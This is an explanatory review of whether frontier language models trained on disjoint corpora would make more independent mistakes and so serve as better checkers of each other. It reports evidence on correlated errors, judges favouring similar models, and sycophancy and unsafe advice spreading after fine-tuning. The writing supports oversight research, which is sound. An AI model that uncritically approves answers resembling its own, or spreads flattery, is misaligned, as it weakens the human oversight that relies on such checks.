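# Training frontier-scale language models on deliberately disjoint data: feasibility, cost and value as an independent check

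## What does it mean to train a model on disjoint data, and why do it?

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Two models have disjoint training data when the texts they learned from overlap little. People increasingly use one model to check another's work, and the check is worth little if both make the same mistakes. Today's leading models learn from much the same text. Training one of them on different text might reduce the mistakes they share, though no one has yet tried this at the scale of the best current models.

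The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique, illustrates the problem. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to digital scans of two journal articles from the 1950s, which joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. When they gave models snippets of the articles to complete, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persists in OpenAI's later GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. They concluded that the most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge public archive of scraped web pages.

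GPT-4o might draft the methods section of a paper, use the phrase, and pass the draft to Claude 3.5 for review. Using a reviewer from a different company would not help if Claude 3.5 has also learned the phrase as ordinary laboratory vocabulary, because it would probably not flag the error. This scenario is hypothetical, since Snoswell and colleagues tested completions rather than reviews, but it goes only slightly beyond what they found.

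A planted falsehood can spread across companies in the same way. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two mock research reports about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were treating it as real. A few months is a short time for new pages to pass through training, so the chatbots may have found them by searching the web while answering. Separate training data would not stop two models from looking up the same bad page.

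### Where a model's data comes from

A corpus is the collection of text a model is trained on. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict this text one token at a time. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, but its size varies somewhat with the software that splits up the text. *Motif 3* (2026), a report from Motif Technologies, describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, but the company's software packs common pairs such as "of the" into a single token. Other developers would count the same text as more than 15 trillion tokens.

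Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, now have training corpora of tens of trillions of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion for its larger model, or roughly 26 trillion words if it were all English prose. The corpus includes web pages, computer code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. OpenAI and many other developers do not publish these details, so most of what outsiders know about training data comes from companies that release their models openly.

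Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding. It trained each one on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. DeepSeek then trained one final model on the specialists' outputs, a technique called distillation. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it teaches a model what counts as a good answer, which is what a checker has to judge.

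### Why accuracy is not enough in a checker

Error correlation is how much more often two models fail on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Two models that each get ten questions in a hundred wrong would both fail on about one question if their errors were independent. If they both fail on eight, their errors are strongly correlated.

A very accurate checker can still miss all of a writer's errors if it makes the same ones. Suppose a writer gets five items in a hundred wrong, and the checker gets only those five wrong, with the same wrong answers. The checker is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when a model acts as judge: it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. A less accurate checker that makes its errors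 on other items could catch all five, but it would also flag more correct answers as wrong.

Experiments with real models support this. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine sets and judge solutions to them. They measured how much more accurate the answers approved by the checker were than the solver's answers overall. The improvement was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from a different model family. It also shrank as the two models' typical solutions became more similar. Stronger models were more likely to approve a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model.

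The bias extends beyond related models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges give higher marks to any model whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for that model's accuracy. In one example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged its smaller sibling to be right 71% of the time and a model from Meta's Llama family 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

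Having a model from a different developer check the work seems to help, though Song (2026) points out in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that a different developer does not guarantee different training data. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. The study was small, and the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the outside model may have just been the better reviewer.

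*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that different models misclassified the same documents far more often than would be expected by chance, and suggests that similar data and procedures are the probable cause. If data is a large part of the cause, training two developers' models on disjoint data should reduce the errors they share.

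### Levels of separation

"Disjoint" can mean at least five things, and a pair of corpora can pass one of these tests and fail the next.

The least demanding test is that no document appears in both corpora. Many models fail even this test. Motif Technologies took about 70% of its corpus from Nemotron, a collection of training data published by the chip company NVIDIA. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium trained with government funding on about 27 trillion tokens, also including Nemotron data. Although Motif gave extra weight to Korean and the consortium to German, their corpora almost certainly share a great many documents. Removing the overlap would be fairly routine. NVIDIA already deletes exact and near-exact copies when it adds new code to its collection, and two developers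 could run the same comparison on each other's corpora if they were willing to show them.

A stricter rule is that the corpora share no sources or sites. Suppose one developer trains on last year's posts from a programming forum and another on this year's. No post appears in both sets, but the same people wrote them, with the same habits and misconceptions. Under the stricter rule, only one developer could train on the forum.

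Even that doesn't fully separate the corpora, because content spreads between sites. Two newspapers that write up the same press release produce different documents with the same content. If one article goes into each corpus, both corpora contain any error in the release. Developers also deliberately create new documents from existing content. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's account of one of its models, describes using Alibaba's Qwen3 model to reword web pages, which yielded 2.1 trillion new tokens, and to translate pages from nine languages into English. A search for matching text would count all of this as new, although any false claims in the original pages are probably still there.

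One way to close the gap is to separate the corpora by period, language or genre. A vintage model, which learns only from text published before a chosen date, cannot have picked up an error that first appeared on the modern web. Separating by language is less reliable. "Vegetative electron microscopy" turned up in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translation error produced the same nonsense phrase as the bad scan. Also, most models advertised for a national language are trained on a mixture that just contains more of that language. German made up 15.3% of the text that Droste and colleagues assembled for the late, high-quality phase of pretraining, even after they deliberately raised its share.

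Corpora in different languages can still be shaped by the same model if it wrote or graded some of the text in each. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents a model that its developers call sovereign, but part of its training text is exercises and solutions generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models. A model used as a grader affects a corpus by determining which text stays in it. NVIDIA found during one training run that its quality filters were giving high scores to uninformative translated pages, including advertisements. It removed about a tenth of that material before publishing the data. Other developers using the same filters would have kept the same low-quality text.

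The last kind of separation concerns the people and firms behind post-training. If two developers hire the same contractor, the same raters may score answers for both under similar instructions, and both models will learn the same standard for a good answer. Shared tasks have a similar effect. NVIDIA publishes its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data, along with the model that scored answers during part of its post-training, a version of Qwen3. Two developers could pretrain on corpora with nothing in common, then use the same published tasks and scoring model, and end up with checkers that reward the same flaws.

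### Two opposed expectations

The question is whether a developer could train a capable model on data that shares so little with its rivals' data that the separation matters, and whether the model's independence would make up for it being less capable.

The hope is that models trained on separate data will make independent judgements. A model cannot learn a false claim from pages it never saw, so two models trained on different pages should make different mistakes, and each could catch some that the other misses. GPT-2 and BERT, which were trained on other collections of text, did not reproduce the nonsense phrase. This supports the idea only a little, because both were also much weaker models and may have failed to learn the phrase for that reason.

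The opposite view is that capable models end up alike whatever they learn from. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) is its best-known statement. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues observed that as image models and text models grow larger, they increasingly represent the same pairs of things as similar or different. They suggested that all such models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If so, two developers could divide the world's text between them and still end up with very similar models.

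Researchers dispute how far this convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that models' representations come to match in each item's near neighbours but not in their overall layout. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, consider the wider claim still open and note that the evidence for it comes mostly from neighbour overlap, a weak form of agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models take in a problem in similar ways but then reason about it differently. On one measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design. Dividing the data would not remove that part if the models share a design, as when Droste and colleagues adopted the design of NVIDIA's model unchanged.

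The argument from convergence to shared mistakes also has a gap, because models that converged on an accurate picture of the world would have few errors left to share. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both observed that the mistakes models still make become more alike as the models become more capable, and this is what worries people. But those models also had a lot of training text in common, so the trend could reflect either convergence or shared data.

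Other sceptics expect the cost alone to rule out disjoint training, regardless of whether models converge. Soofi S is small by current standards, using about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) for each token, compared with 49 billion for DeepSeek's larger model. Training it still took about 253,000 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's B200 chips. A developer building a separate checker at the frontier would have to pay for a far larger run, remove much of the best available text from its corpus, and replace the ready-made data, filters and graders that its rivals can download.

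## How alike are the mistakes of today's models?

Paying for a separate corpus makes sense only if today's models share many mistakes, and they do. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer roughly two to three times as often as they would by random guessing. The overlap is larger among more accurate models. The cause is much less clear, because nearly all the evidence comes from comparing finished models whose developers do not disclose their training data.

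### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by their scores on a fixed test. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied the answers of 349 openly available models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied the answers of 71 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. They left out correct answers because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

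When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. A few pairs gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

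A regression then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement when the other characteristics stay the same. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures (network designs), gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 5. On HELM, the same increase in accuracy added about 13.5 points, while sharing a company added only 2.2. Replacing a checker with a more accurate one from another company may therefore lead to more shared errors.

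The architecture figure is hard to interpret because many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of someone else's model. Two models with the same architecture therefore often have the same pretraining too, so some of those 7.6 points could come from shared pretraining data.

Models also make similar mistakes outside multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated some of the pairings by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants independently. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor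 candidates, but the gap is very large.

Finally, they used models as judges, treating one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, most of all those from its own company. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. If a company measured its new model this way, the score would depend partly on which judge it chose.

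### Allowing for accuracy and confidence

Counting matching answers ignores how confident each model was, so an answer given a 51% probability counts the same as one given 99%. Goel and colleagues designed a measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), that uses the full probabilities.

It starts with observed agreement, which is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, the chance of agreement is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options. Observed agreement is the average of these chances over all the questions.

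Next comes the agreement to expect from two independent models that are equally accurate. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, then:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct option. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the share of the possible excess agreement that actually occurs:

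CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score near 1 means they agree almost completely.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 on question 1 and 0.8 on question 2. The other model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A on question 1 and B on question 2.

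- Observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on question 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on question 2, for an average of 0.61.
- Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.
- CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21.

An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong. It would give this pair a perfect 1 because both got question 1 right and question 2 wrong.

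Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Kim and colleagues also used this leaderboard, so the two findings are not fully independent, although the HELM results come from a separate set of answers.

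They also measured judges' bias towards similar models. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. More accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, which inflates that figure. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

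Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues had small models label data for larger ones to learn from, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The small models had already trained on the tasks and averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the larger models started at 75.1%. After learning from the small models' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

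Some of the gain came from knowledge that the larger model lacked. After learning from the supervisor, the larger model reached 42.2% accuracy on questions that the supervisor got right but that the larger model got wrong even when trained on correct labels. Where both had been wrong, its accuracy was only about 12%, roughly what random changes between training runs would produce. So a weaker model can have knowledge that a stronger one lacks, as a weaker checker would need to.

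### Evidence from 2026

Later studies have found shared errors on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Averaging should help on such questions if the errors are independent, because answers that are too high offset answers that are too low. But averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each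 question. Errors from different models did not cancel much either. The correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

One cause was that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards about a million. But this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated each time it answered the same question. With the tendency removed, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at between 0.60 and 0.69.

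These were small models, with at most 72 billion parameters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested frontier models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as judges that picked the better of two answers. Frontier judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate, so they may have made many errors that the frontier judges didn't. Still, 0.07 would be surprisingly low if learning from the same web pages were enough to make models fail together, because open-weight models learn from the web too.

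Other researchers have also found that belonging to the same family, or line of models, makes little difference to how alike models' mistakes are. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found substantial correlations in mixed committees of models, but the effect of family was not distinguishable from zero after adjusting for capability and subject. *Hidden Clones* (2026) is an exception. It studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their records of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Even so, the 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

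The weak effect of family may mean that companies train on nearly the same data, in which case a truly separate corpus could still help. It may instead mean that data has little influence on which mistakes a model makes, and a separate corpus would then be a waste of money.

### Two high correlations to treat with caution

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events from the prediction website Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro describes the three models as effectively a single oracle with some noise.

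The figures are less striking than they look. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Because the outcome is the same for every model, errors can correlate even when the forecasts don't. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would correlate at about 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from forecasts on the same questions.

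Spiro's comparison of the models' biases with human biases may be more informative about the role of training data. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the models and Metaculus's human forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of events in the same topics. Both overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points. This suggests that models absorb biases common among the people who write their training text. If so, two corpora with no documents in common could still pass on the same bias. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

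*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.85 and 0.98, among the error patterns of four companies' models. Fukui asked the models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions. Fukui concludes that the bias comes from the text all the models learn from.

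That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 3,000 questions, because each correlation compares the models' error rates on only ten features. Also, 43.6% of the unanimous errors were about whether a script has a religious use. People have written religious texts in a great many scripts, so the models may have used a broader definition of religious use than the database does. Without that feature, the average correlation was still 0.87, so differing definitions don't fully explain the similarity.

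### Shared behaviour and distinct styles

Models from different families can also respond alike to the same bad training. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five finished models (trained them further on a small dataset). In one experiment, the dataset contained unsafe medical advice. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to medical questions and to questions on other subjects, such as home repairs.

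The two rates rose together, and after a standard transformation of the percentages, all five models fell close to the same straight line. When one model was left out, the line fitted to the others predicted very well how sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) would spread in it, and moderately well how unsafe advice would. OLMo 3 was an exception for some subjects. If two developers' post-training data contained the same flaw, it would probably spread through both models in much the same way, even if their pretraining differed. But Mukherjee and colleagues used models that were already pretrained, and did not measure how much the models' pretraining data overlapped.

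Models' writing styles are still easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained on chatbots' answers identified which of five companies' models had written a response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The same method distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from its own post-trained version with 96.8% accuracy. Those two have the same pretraining, so a model can have a recognisable style without having learned from different text. A checker with a different style could therefore still accept the same false claim.

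Style is still somewhat relevant, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It estimated how many patterns of wording two models' answers to open-ended prompts shared by measuring how well a program could compress the answers together. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. Similarity in the answers' meaning did not predict shared errors.

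### Possible causes of the overlap

Shared training text is one explanation among several, and most of the others would survive a division of the data.

The questions themselves can make models' mistakes look alike. Some questions are hard for everyone, and some wrong options attract anyone with partial knowledge. CAPA and the random baseline used by Kim and colleagues both treat all wrong options as equally tempting, so an especially tempting one raises the measured similarity. Goel and colleagues did check the effect of difficulty. They grouped questions by how many models got them right and found almost the same similarity at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest questions.

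Tieman and Markou corrected for tempting wrong options. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and counted only agreement beyond that. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar wording and 0.086 for the least similar. This is the most careful measurement so far of recent frontier models, but the correction can remove too little agreement or too much. It uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still add to the excess. It may also remove some of the effect of shared data, since a wrong option may be tempting because all 38 models were trained on the same false claim.

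On multiple-choice tests, some models favour a particular answer letter when they guess, so two models that both favour A will agree on wrong answers without sharing any beliefs. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern followed the answer letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one very small model. Little remained after Ali removed the effect of guessing. Letter preference cannot explain the Fermi results, because those questions had no options to choose from.

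If a test's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible errors in the key, and removing them changed the average shared error by only 5.3%. But their models got most questions badly wrong, and flawed keys are a bigger problem for very accurate models. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model scores 94%, half of its apparent errors could be correct answers. Flawed keys could therefore explain some of the rise in shared errors with accuracy, and no one would want to train away that part because the models' answers are right.

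**Architecture.** Almost all leading models are transformers, a design in which the network compares each token with the others around it. Goel and colleagues compared two models from the Falcon family, a transformer and one with a different design called Mamba, with transformers of similar accuracy from Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral. These are the CAPA scores:

| Pair | Before post-training | After post-training |
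|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Before post-training, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different designs. This suggests that something else they shared, perhaps their data, mattered more than architecture. But the Falcon transformer was more like the other companies' transformers than Falcon Mamba was, so architecture may also have had some effect. The comparison includes too few models to show how much.

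Every pair in the table became more alike after post-training, and the score for the Falcon and Mistral transformers rose more than sixfold. Among the 130 models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy for those with post-training. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction datasets. Developers may also train on one another's outputs. Part of the increase could come from the measure itself, because CAPA gives low scores to pairs that spread their probability over many options, and post-training often makes models more confident.

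**Pretraining data.** Shared pretraining data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but the evidence is indirect. Fukui infers it from four companies' models making the same errors, which would also be expected under most of the other explanations. None of these studies measured the overlap between two models' training text and tested whether pairs with more overlap shared more errors. Outsiders could not do this for most frontier models without access to the corpora.

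Even with access to the training corpora, comparing finished models would not separate the causes of their shared mistakes, because companies that use similar data also tend to use similar architectures, post-training methods and filters. Goel and colleagues note that showing cause and effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which no one yet knows how to do reliably. The most direct test of data's effect is to train models that differ only in their training text and see whether they make different mistakes.

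## Does separate training data produce different mistakes?

Two models trained on entirely separate data can still turn out almost identical. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues showed this with image generators in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023). They removed duplicates from a large collection of face photographs, drew two subsets with no photographs in common, and trained one generator on each. Both generators then turned the same random noise into a face. Generators trained on 100 photographs or fewer produced near copies of their own training photographs, so the two faces were unrelated. With about 100,000 photographs each, the two generators produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the photographs in either subset.

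If language models behave the same way, two developers who split the web at random and each trained on one part would pay for two models that make the same mistakes.

### Why separate halves give the same model

The generators were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. In training, the software adds random noise to a photograph, the network guesses the original, and the software adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two. The agreement then follows in four steps:

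1. Many different faces could lie behind one noisy image. The guess with the smallest expected error is the average of those faces, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image.
2. That average depends on the distribution of faces, meaning how common each sort of face is among all such photographs. It does not depend on which photographs someone happened to collect.
3. Two large random subsets represent the distribution about equally well, so both networks learn to make nearly the same guess for every noisy image.
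4. To produce a face, a generator starts from noise and repeatedly moves the image a little way towards its current guess. Two networks that make the same guesses, and receive the same random noise along the way, arrive at the same face.

Similarly, two large random opinion polls of the same voters give nearly the same result even if nobody answers both. But if both use the same misleading question, they will be wrong by about the same amount.

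Kadkhodaie and colleagues found an error of this sort in their networks. Even 100,000 photographs are far too few to determine the distribution of faces, so what a network learns also depends on biases from its design and training procedure. These biases work well for photographs. The researchers also trained networks on artificial images for which the best way to remove noise is known and differs from the one these biases favor. The networks came close to the best method but kept some unnecessary patterns. Two networks of the same design would probably share this error however their developers divided the data.

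The standard division of error into bias and variance shows what happens as the amount of data grows. Imagine training a model on every possible sample of a given size and averaging the predictions. Let b be the error of that average on some item, and let v be the average squared distance between a single model's prediction and the average. A single model's expected squared error is then b² + v. Two models trained on independent samples both have the error b, but their departures from the average are unrelated. So:

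shared fraction of squared error = b² / (b² + v)

Suppose b² is 1 and v is 3. The expected squared error is 4, and a quarter of it is shared. If ten times as much data cuts v to 0.3, the error falls to 1.3, but 77% of it is now shared. Although each model is much more accurate, a second one is much less useful as a check. This may partly explain why more accurate models share more of their mistakes, though there are other possible causes.

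Two language models would converge on how people write, which does not always match what is true. Random halves of the web contain the same popular misconceptions in about the same proportions, so models trained on each half would learn those misconceptions along with the facts.

### Limits of the agreement

Even with 100,000 photographs each, the two generators are not quite the same. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, including with two other training objectives. They then added noise to 200 real images and compared the directions in which the two networks changed each image to remove the noise. The directions were very similar with heavy noise, but with the lightest noise they tested, the similarity fell to 0.55, where 1 means identical directions.

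The two networks diverged at light noise levels, where they also performed worst. The network tested at these levels barely improved the image, and at the lightest level it moved the image further from the original. So the networks agreed on the broad structure of a face, which they had learned well, but differed on fine detail, which they had learned less well. Some of their remaining errors therefore differed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants independent checkers.

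In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained image generators of two designs on separate sets of 30,000 faces and again got similar outputs. They then replaced the networks with a simple formula that uses only the average image and how the pixels vary together. The formula gave almost identical images for the two sets, and these looked a lot like the networks' outputs. Large random subsets have nearly the same averages and patterns of variation, which seems to account for much of the agreement. In their theory, disagreement eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training images, but fine details need many more images than broad features before they start to match. The real networks disagreed much more than the formula predicts, so the formula explains only part of their behaviour.

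Dividing training documents at random between two developers may lead their models to make different mistakes about obscure facts but the same mistakes about common ones. A dataset of ten trillion tokens is an enormous sample of English grammar, but it might include only three documents that mention an obscure chemical. If those documents were divided at random, one model might learn about the chemical from a good source and the other from a bad one.

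The similarity of the images can also exaggerate how much the generators have in common. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' generators add fresh random noise at each step of drawing a face, and the original experiment gave both generators the same noise throughout. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) used the same generators and found that the similarity between images averaged 0.91 with the same added noise, but only 0.02 with different added noise. Changing the starting noise made little difference. Emmerling and colleagues also got similar images from two generators trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each, so similar images do not prove that the models have learned the full distribution.

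Other kinds of image generator rarely agree like this. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found the effect across many diffusion models but not in two older types, GANs and VAEs. They took this as a sign that the older types fail to learn the underlying distribution. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the older types can map noise to images in many equally good ways, so two models could learn the same distribution and still turn the same noise into different images.

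Wang and colleagues also note that their explanation applies less directly to language models, which choose one token after another at random. But the argument from the distribution still applies, because training rewards a language model for matching the true probabilities of the next token. Two random halves of a huge corpus would give nearly the same probabilities for anything that appears often enough.

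### When the data differs in kind

All of this assumes that the two sets are random samples of the same material. Wang and colleagues also tested sets that differed systematically. They ranked the faces along one of the main ways in which the images vary, then trained one generator on images from the top of the ranking and another on images from the bottom. The results were much less alike than those from random subsets of the same size. In both comparisons the two training sets had no photographs in common, so the lower agreement came from the difference in the kind of images they contained.

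That experiment compared images, but *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) measured mistakes directly, using 82 models that name the object in a photograph. It compared a standard model with others that differed from it in increasingly basic ways: the random starting point, the training settings, the architecture, the training objective, and finally the dataset. To separate the effect of these differences from that of accuracy, it mostly used models that scored between 74% and 78%. The more basic the difference, the more often only one of the two models got a photograph right, and this happened most often when the models were trained on different datasets.

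The differences made combining the models useful. The standard model scored 76.5% and ALIGN, which was trained on very different data, scored 75.5%, but together they scored 83.4%. CLIP, also trained on very different data, was better than the standard model at recognising human-made things but worse at nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's developers collected its data independently and in a very different way. They cite an earlier finding that, by contrast, models trained on subsets of one dataset are no more accurate when combined than a single model trained on all of it.

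The models differed in training objective as well as data. CLIP and ALIGN learned by matching images with text, while the standard model learned from a fixed list of labels. The pairs of models whose mistakes differed most tended to differ in both data and objective, so some of the benefit may come from the objective.

Controlled experiments on language models have so far used only very small models. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) divided text such as Shakespeare's works or simple children's stories into 80 blocks and varied how many blocks two models shared in training, from none to all. The more blocks the models shared, the more alike their internal representations became. Training the models on the same whole collections, each with its own style, had a similar effect.

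Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, compared the effects of training on separate documents and training on a second language. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 scales, for example whether "wedding dress" was closer to "red" or to "white". Their baseline was the disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point. The table gives the median disagreement between English-only and bilingual models beyond that baseline.

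| What the two models had in equal amounts | Same English documents | Separate English documents |
|---|---|---|
| English training | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Adding a second language increased disagreement in all 32 comparisons, though some of the estimates for individual languages are quite uncertain. Using separate English documents made no consistent difference, as it slightly increased the median in one row of the table and reduced it in the other. The separate documents came from the same source, so this resembles the experiment with two halves of a face collection, which had a similar result.

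Li and colleagues did find an effect of shared documents, perhaps because their collections were so small. A model trained on little text depends heavily on the particular sample, as the generators trained on 100 photographs did.

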